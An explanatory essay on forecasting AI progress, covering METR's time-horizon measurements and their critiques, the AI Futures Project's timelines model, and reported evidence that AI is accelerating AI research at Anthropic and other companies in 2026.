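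log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes, in minutes. β determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length, and for a given β, a higher α means a more capable agent. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39.

In METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the model succeeded at 50% of tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of tasks that take 25 minutes. A curve through those two points has an α of about 4.01 and a β of about 0.565, which gives a predicted success rate of about 26% on tasks that take a person eight hours.

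The horizon measures task difficulty, so it doesn't show how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

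### From two seconds to sixteen hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the series back to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that could complete tasks of about two seconds. The model behind the original ChatGPT managed about 30 seconds. These are METR's 50% horizons for some later models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
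| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the earlier example because METR had changed its tasks by then.

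In that January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two sets of models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Going from 16 hours to a month of work takes 3.4 doublings, so the choice of suite changes the forecast date by nearly four months.

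METR also switched testing software at the same time, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new.

The intervals at the bottom of the table are wide because the suite had too few hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about its upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so Mythos Preview's figure is a lower bound.

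Harder tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do it. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated how long the others would take. The data are therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for a forecast.

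### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results by Kinniment and colleagues, who used more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate amounts to tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

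The models did worse when a task required judgement. METR, which designs AI evaluations itself, asked them to design new ones, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's explanation that reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, works well for coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This explanation resembles Narayanan's distinction between closed and open tasks.

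The work-week horizon therefore applies to work that a computer can check. For a milestone that depends on judgement, such as AI that runs a research programme, the trend gives at best a rough earliest date. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

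A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches 167 hours is:

wait = doubling time × log2(167 / current horizon)

From 16 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, which takes 3.4 doublings. The same sum for the ends of Mythos Preview's interval, and for a 40-hour work week, gives:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
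|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (Mythos Preview, low end) | 4.3 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours (Mythos Preview, high end) | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |

Extrapolating from 16 hours in spring 2026 gives a date of spring 2027 at the faster rate and spring 2028 at the slower one. Using the ends of the interval widens the range to between autumn 2026 and autumn 2028. Extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra's figure of one work week, starting at its release in September 2026, gives spring 2027 or late 2027.

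The high end of Mythos Preview's interval now looks too high. If its horizon had been 55 hours in the spring, GPT-6 Astra, a newer and presumably stronger model, should have scored well above 40 hours in the autumn. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed the tasks again.

In April 2026, Lee assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six or seven months, and expected AI to complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, the forecast for week-long tasks was too cautious.

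The doubling time now contributes more uncertainty than the starting point. The 3.6-month estimate is recent and comes from a suite with longer tasks. The seven-month estimate covers a longer period, but the models before 2023 could do only very short tasks and were trained differently. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January revision, argues that the fast rate will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small training budget many times over, but it can't keep doing so once that budget is a large part of the total. The November update showed no sign of such a slowdown, though it could still come in 2027.

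*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a different set of tasks and finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Its horizons are much longer than METR's, at about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24 minutes for GPT-4. The choice of tasks seems to affect the doubling time less than it affects the horizons.

The shape of the trend is also an assumption. METR compared several shapes on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which each doubling would take less time than the last. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowing. But it also says that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and that tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. So the past data can't rule out a ceiling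 somewhere above a work week. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons as one input to a larger model, which allows for changes in the rate.

### When half the time isn't enough

An agent with a 50% horizon of one month would fail half of its month-long tasks. That failure rate might be acceptable if results were quick to check and a second attempt were cheap. Few employers would accept it from an unsupervised system, so the 80% horizon better matches "little human input."

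The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple relationship between the two horizons. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as with the half-life of a radioactive substance. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is:

log(0.8) / log(0.5) = 0.32

On this reading, an agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about five hours and 99% of tasks lasting 14 minutes.

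METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant rate of mistakes would imply. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, or 18% of its 50% horizon. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate would imply, and less often on long ones. A constant rate would give it a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 26% on METR's curve.

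Repeated attempts at the same task give a clearer reason to doubt that tasks of the same length are equally hard for an agent. If GPT-5 had an even chance at every two-hour task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about one task in 32. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. So the 50% horizon marks a length at which some tasks are easy for the agent and others are too hard for it. A manager who knew which tasks the agent could do could get a success rate well above 50% by assigning it only those.

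The rate of mistakes could still be constant within each task, but low on easy tasks and high on hard ones. The horizon curve can't show whether this is true, because it gives only the average success rate for each task length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the failure rates can't be identified from time-horizon curves but can be from repeated runs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both METR's curve and an exponential-decay curve on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order, and the paper describes METR's curve as a convenient form rather than an account of how reasoning breaks down.

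AI would take longer to reach month-long tasks if it had to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon must double 5.4 times to grow from four hours to a work month of 167 hours, which would take 19 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one. Counting from spring 2026, it would reach a month in late 2027 or mid-2029. This assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, and METR finds very similar trends for them. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

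### Whether human time measures difficulty

The extrapolation treats each doubling of task length as the same amount of progress, so going from three minutes to 30 counts as much as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI based on which systems succeeded at it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

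Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An AI system could therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 300 was much harder. METR fitted a straight line, which did not capture this flat stretch.

To test whether their curves were better, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. On average, both models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one for each AI system, and these did no better than the straight line.

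The exponential trend mostly holds up. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge it, and when they plotted the AI systems' underlying abilities without converting them to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. Their finding matters more for forecasts, because nobody has shown that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between week-long and month-long tasks, AI could get through that range sooner than the table suggests. If difficulty rises steeply there, it would take longer.

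The time a task takes people is also a much poorer guide to its difficulty for AI in some other kinds of work. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon would be a weak basis for predicting when AI will complete such work alone.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

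Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are realistic and that its figures for how long they take humans are accurate. Witkin disputes both assumptions in *Against the METR graph*, which concerns the original suite of 170 tasks.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A program scores them, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, and in its original results no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result. METR had reported that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The 30% figure is old, and the leading horizon has since grown from about an hour to about a work week. But the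 objection still applies to the kind of work METR measures, as the results on judgement in November show.

Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could check had solutions on the public internet, so models could have learned the answers in training. Memorised answers would lengthen the measured horizons, and would make the trend too steep if newer models had memorised more than older ones.

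His most serious criticism is about how METR measured human completion times. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 of its tasks, about three per task, and recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. Witkin mentions that they could also earn bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for beating everybody else, so the effect of the pay is less clear than he suggests. METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but it attributes this to hiring people who have to work out things that a regular employee would already know. It advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

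The effect of these errors on a forecast depends on whether they grow with the length of the task. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. AI would then reach month-long tasks one doubling later than forecast, or 3.6 months at the present rate. An error that grows with task length distorts the forecast more, because it changes the doubling time. METR's estimates for its longest tasks are the most likely source of such an error, since few people have done those tasks. Witkin concludes that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong for programming work that a computer can check, where a separate benchmark shows a similar trend, but he is right that METR's sample can't represent people in general.

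### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam compares the benchmark with records of how AI performs inside Google and OpenAI. In November 2026, he estimated that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that the benchmark's 80% horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

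Naam didn't have METR measurements for those models, so he inferred their benchmark horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. He used a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The four hours shown for Mythos Preview on METR's chart is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but the two figures are for different models.

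METR's caveats explain part of the gap. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows a field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A task that takes 160 minutes by METR's measure might then take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes. The remaining factor of about three could come from messier tasks, errors in the inferred horizons, or both. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

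If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. But Naam says the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend.

The success rates that OpenAI published in November make that claim less clear. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks by themselves") reports them for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of this table come from drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each range:

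| | March 2026 | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6. If the latest figures are from October, it doubled every five months, not much slower than the benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly changed. OpenAI's agents improved a great deal on long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, so whether progress looks fast or slow depends on the success rate a forecaster chooses. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they require extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks. With only two points for each date, even the 50% figures are rough.

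OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the success rates would understate progress. Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Task length would have to double 6.2 times to grow from 2.2 hours in October 2026 to a work month. If each doubling takes five months, agents would reach a 50% success rate on OpenAI's month-long tasks in spring 2029, about two years later than the benchmark's present rate suggests.

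When a task has an exact specification, the benchmark can instead underestimate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run). Such projects would take a person many weeks or months. The browser and compiler had flaws, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested.

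## Modelling when AI research will be automated

Many forecasters first try to predict when AI research will be automated, because AI systems that design better AI systems could bring forward the dates for all other work, such as drafting contracts or driving trucks. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project built a scenario, AI 2027, on this idea in April 2025. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, arrives by early 2028.

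The time-horizon forecasts leave this effect out because they extrapolate a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Model, which the same group released at the end of December 2025, is meant to include it.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts from estimates of how much computing power and how many researchers the leading AI companies will have. It combines hardware and better methods into one quantity:

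effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains its next model with four times as much computing power, and its new methods need only a third as much to reach a given ability, its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. The modellers convert effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

The feedback loop has three stages. AI first takes over coding, which lets the company run more experiments. It then acquires research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Finally, AI that can do both raises software efficiency, so the next AI system is better at coding and choosing experiments.

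AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone also requires research taste, so it usually comes later. A further milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, requires AI to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Imagine a ten-day research cycle, with five days spent writing code and five waiting for an experiment. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the cycle takes seven and a half days, so research is only about 1.33 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Better research taste can reduce the total time spent waiting, because a team that chooses its experiments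 well needs fewer of them.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. At first the modellers used METR's time horizons, but they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

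In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other anchors. One is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. They extrapolate this relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it reaches an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but a company can also increase it without improving its AI, by using more of its chips to serve customers.

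They prefer the other new anchor, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at these companies. Uplift is harder to measure than revenue or time horizons, but they have a clearer idea of how much of it an Automated Coder would provide.

Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates with all three anchors, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three estimates. The modellers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

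### Working the uplift anchor

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate:

wait = doubling time × log2((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2 and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his doubling time of five months, this would take 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, it would take 15 months and arrive in November 2027.

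The faster rate comes from staff surveys at Anthropic. Employees' reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The modellers lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because one model in the period, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

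The starting uplift can matter more than the doubling time:

| Present uplift | Uplift at Automated Coder | Date if doubling takes 5 months | Date if doubling takes 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 20 | Spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 2 | 20 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The 1.04 is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 uplift found in a METR study. METR thought this range was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4 is the average from Anthropic's April survey, whose respondents probably overestimated their uplift. Kokotajlo's 2 is a judgement between these sources. The choice of uplift can move the date in the table by more than two and a half years. The 32 is the full model's median for the uplift at Automated Coder.

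The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding and speeds up its own improvement. Other things being equal, this makes the model's forecast dates earlier than the simple formula's.

### Revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

The title *AI 2027* suggests more certainty than its authors had. In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of them explains that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts but close to the year most of them considered most likely, around 2027 or 2028. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, while the model they used at the time gave December 2028.

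| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model gave later dates than the previous one, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding.

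The forecasts moved earlier again in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to METR's revised task suite and results for newly tested models, which both suggested a faster trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's forecast also moved earlier because he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. The three forecasters gave only a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner, because many other researchers expected it later.

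The August revision was small and came with the two new anchors. The modellers also added a delay they had left out, the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from improved methods. This made very fast progress less likely.

In August the forecasters agreed much more about how early an Automated Coder might arrive than about how late. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. But Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland put his median later than the model's partly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short.

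November's change was much larger than it appears in the table, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

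### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

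METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores that METR measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. The technical document for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the inclusion of the newer models.

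The 1.9 figure depends considerably on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other analysis choices, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration isn't real.

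METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The index may also exaggerate progress, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year.

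Staff reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. In the earlier example of the ten-day research cycle, coding 12 times as fast would make research only 1.85 times as fast.

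### How "twice as fast" becomes 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. This is consistent with splitting the overall factor of 2 into two factors that multiply, one for AI and one for everything else. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the factors are:

AI: 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Everything else: 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

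Their product is 2. Taking 80% of the *extra* progress instead gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Starting from the benchmark's 1.9, the two methods give 1.67 and 1.72. All four results are close to 1.7, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

The inputs matter much more. The multiplying method gives 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. With the 1.4 that METR got by including other developers, it gives 1.3. All of these results also depend on the 80% being right.

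A 1.7-times speedup in overall progress, if that figure is right, would be a bigger change than making staff 1.7 times as productive. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had estimated a labour uplift of about 1.7 but expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Computing power explains part of the difference. Suppose half of past progress came from using more computing power, and that half continued at its old rate. The other half would have to become 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

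### Several methods, mostly giving 2027

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's own automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
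| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

To get the last result, they ran the existing model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs that matched their reading of METR's findings. Few runs matched. Even Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

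A result this unexpected could mean that reality matches one of the model's unusual runs, in which case February 2027 is a reasonable estimate. It could also mean that the model is wrong, in which case even the runs that fit the result may be a poor basis for forecasting. The modellers looked for mistakes but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

They also tried keeping only the runs in which AI had already produced an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, which gave later dates. Most of the other surviving runs had been below 1.2 in May, so they had risen more steeply to reach 1.7 by November and kept rising quickly afterwards.

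The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several depend on data from Anthropic and the first is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. However, most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too late.

Taking everything into account, all the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August they had similarly assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible.

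### What the companies measure themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to the fourth level (AL4) on Anthropic's scale of research automation, where people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a mistake in how Claude judges research could affect the result.

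Forecasts based on the index can give very different dates, depending on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share rose from 1% to 26% in six months and kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 90% in late 2027. If it followed an S-curve, it would reach 90% around February 2027. The commentator Benjamin Todd, whom TheZvi quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

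Even if the share reached 90%, Anthropic might not have a Superhuman AI Researcher, because the last 10% might include deciding what to study, which could affect progress more than hundreds of routine experiments. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. This is consistent with the 26% because Claude can lead a task while a person supervises it, which also makes the index a poor measure of work done without human input.

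Anthropic has also tested how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The fall from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that one new model's score isn't enough to establish a trend.

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace have been more cautious than METR's. One of its safety thresholds is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2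 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had by 15 July may already have crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call an uncertain estimate close to 2 "less than 2" or "about 2". The choice matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time it reaches the threshold.

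OpenAI describes its progress as a series of research jobs. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern is much less capable than a Superhuman AI Researcher. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take four to eight hours, so work lasting several days presumably needs a lot of checking. The March 2028 target is later than the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, but the two aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI could build a useful automated researcher before it would choose AI alone over the best human team in the world.

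Google's leaders have made less specific claims. The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. This describes models that assist researchers, so it gives little support to any particular date for full automation.

### The evidence outsiders can't see

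Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the roughly 100-page report that METR submitted, though METR could disclose which conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate report from Anthropic.

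McCandlish's concern is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the 80% figure that the AI Futures Project used to get its 1.7. They can check the benchmark trend more easily, but it alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

There is some reason to trust METR's judgement, since it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the August report understated the acceleration. But METR could still be mistaken, even if it is independent, especially with evidence this ambiguous.

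### Slower and faster views of 2027

Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings support earlier dates but disagrees with the AI Futures Project about how early. On thezvi, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His median is therefore probably only months later than the AI Futures Project's.

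He also argues that people shouldn't have needed METR's report to change their forecasts so much. AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months, and Anthropic had already given an estimate of at least 1.5 in its document for the model Opus 5.5. This is a fair criticism of forecasters who ignored the companies, but the AI Futures Project had a reason to discount their claims, because employees who believe strongly in their products, and whose companies benefit from attention, aren't neutral.

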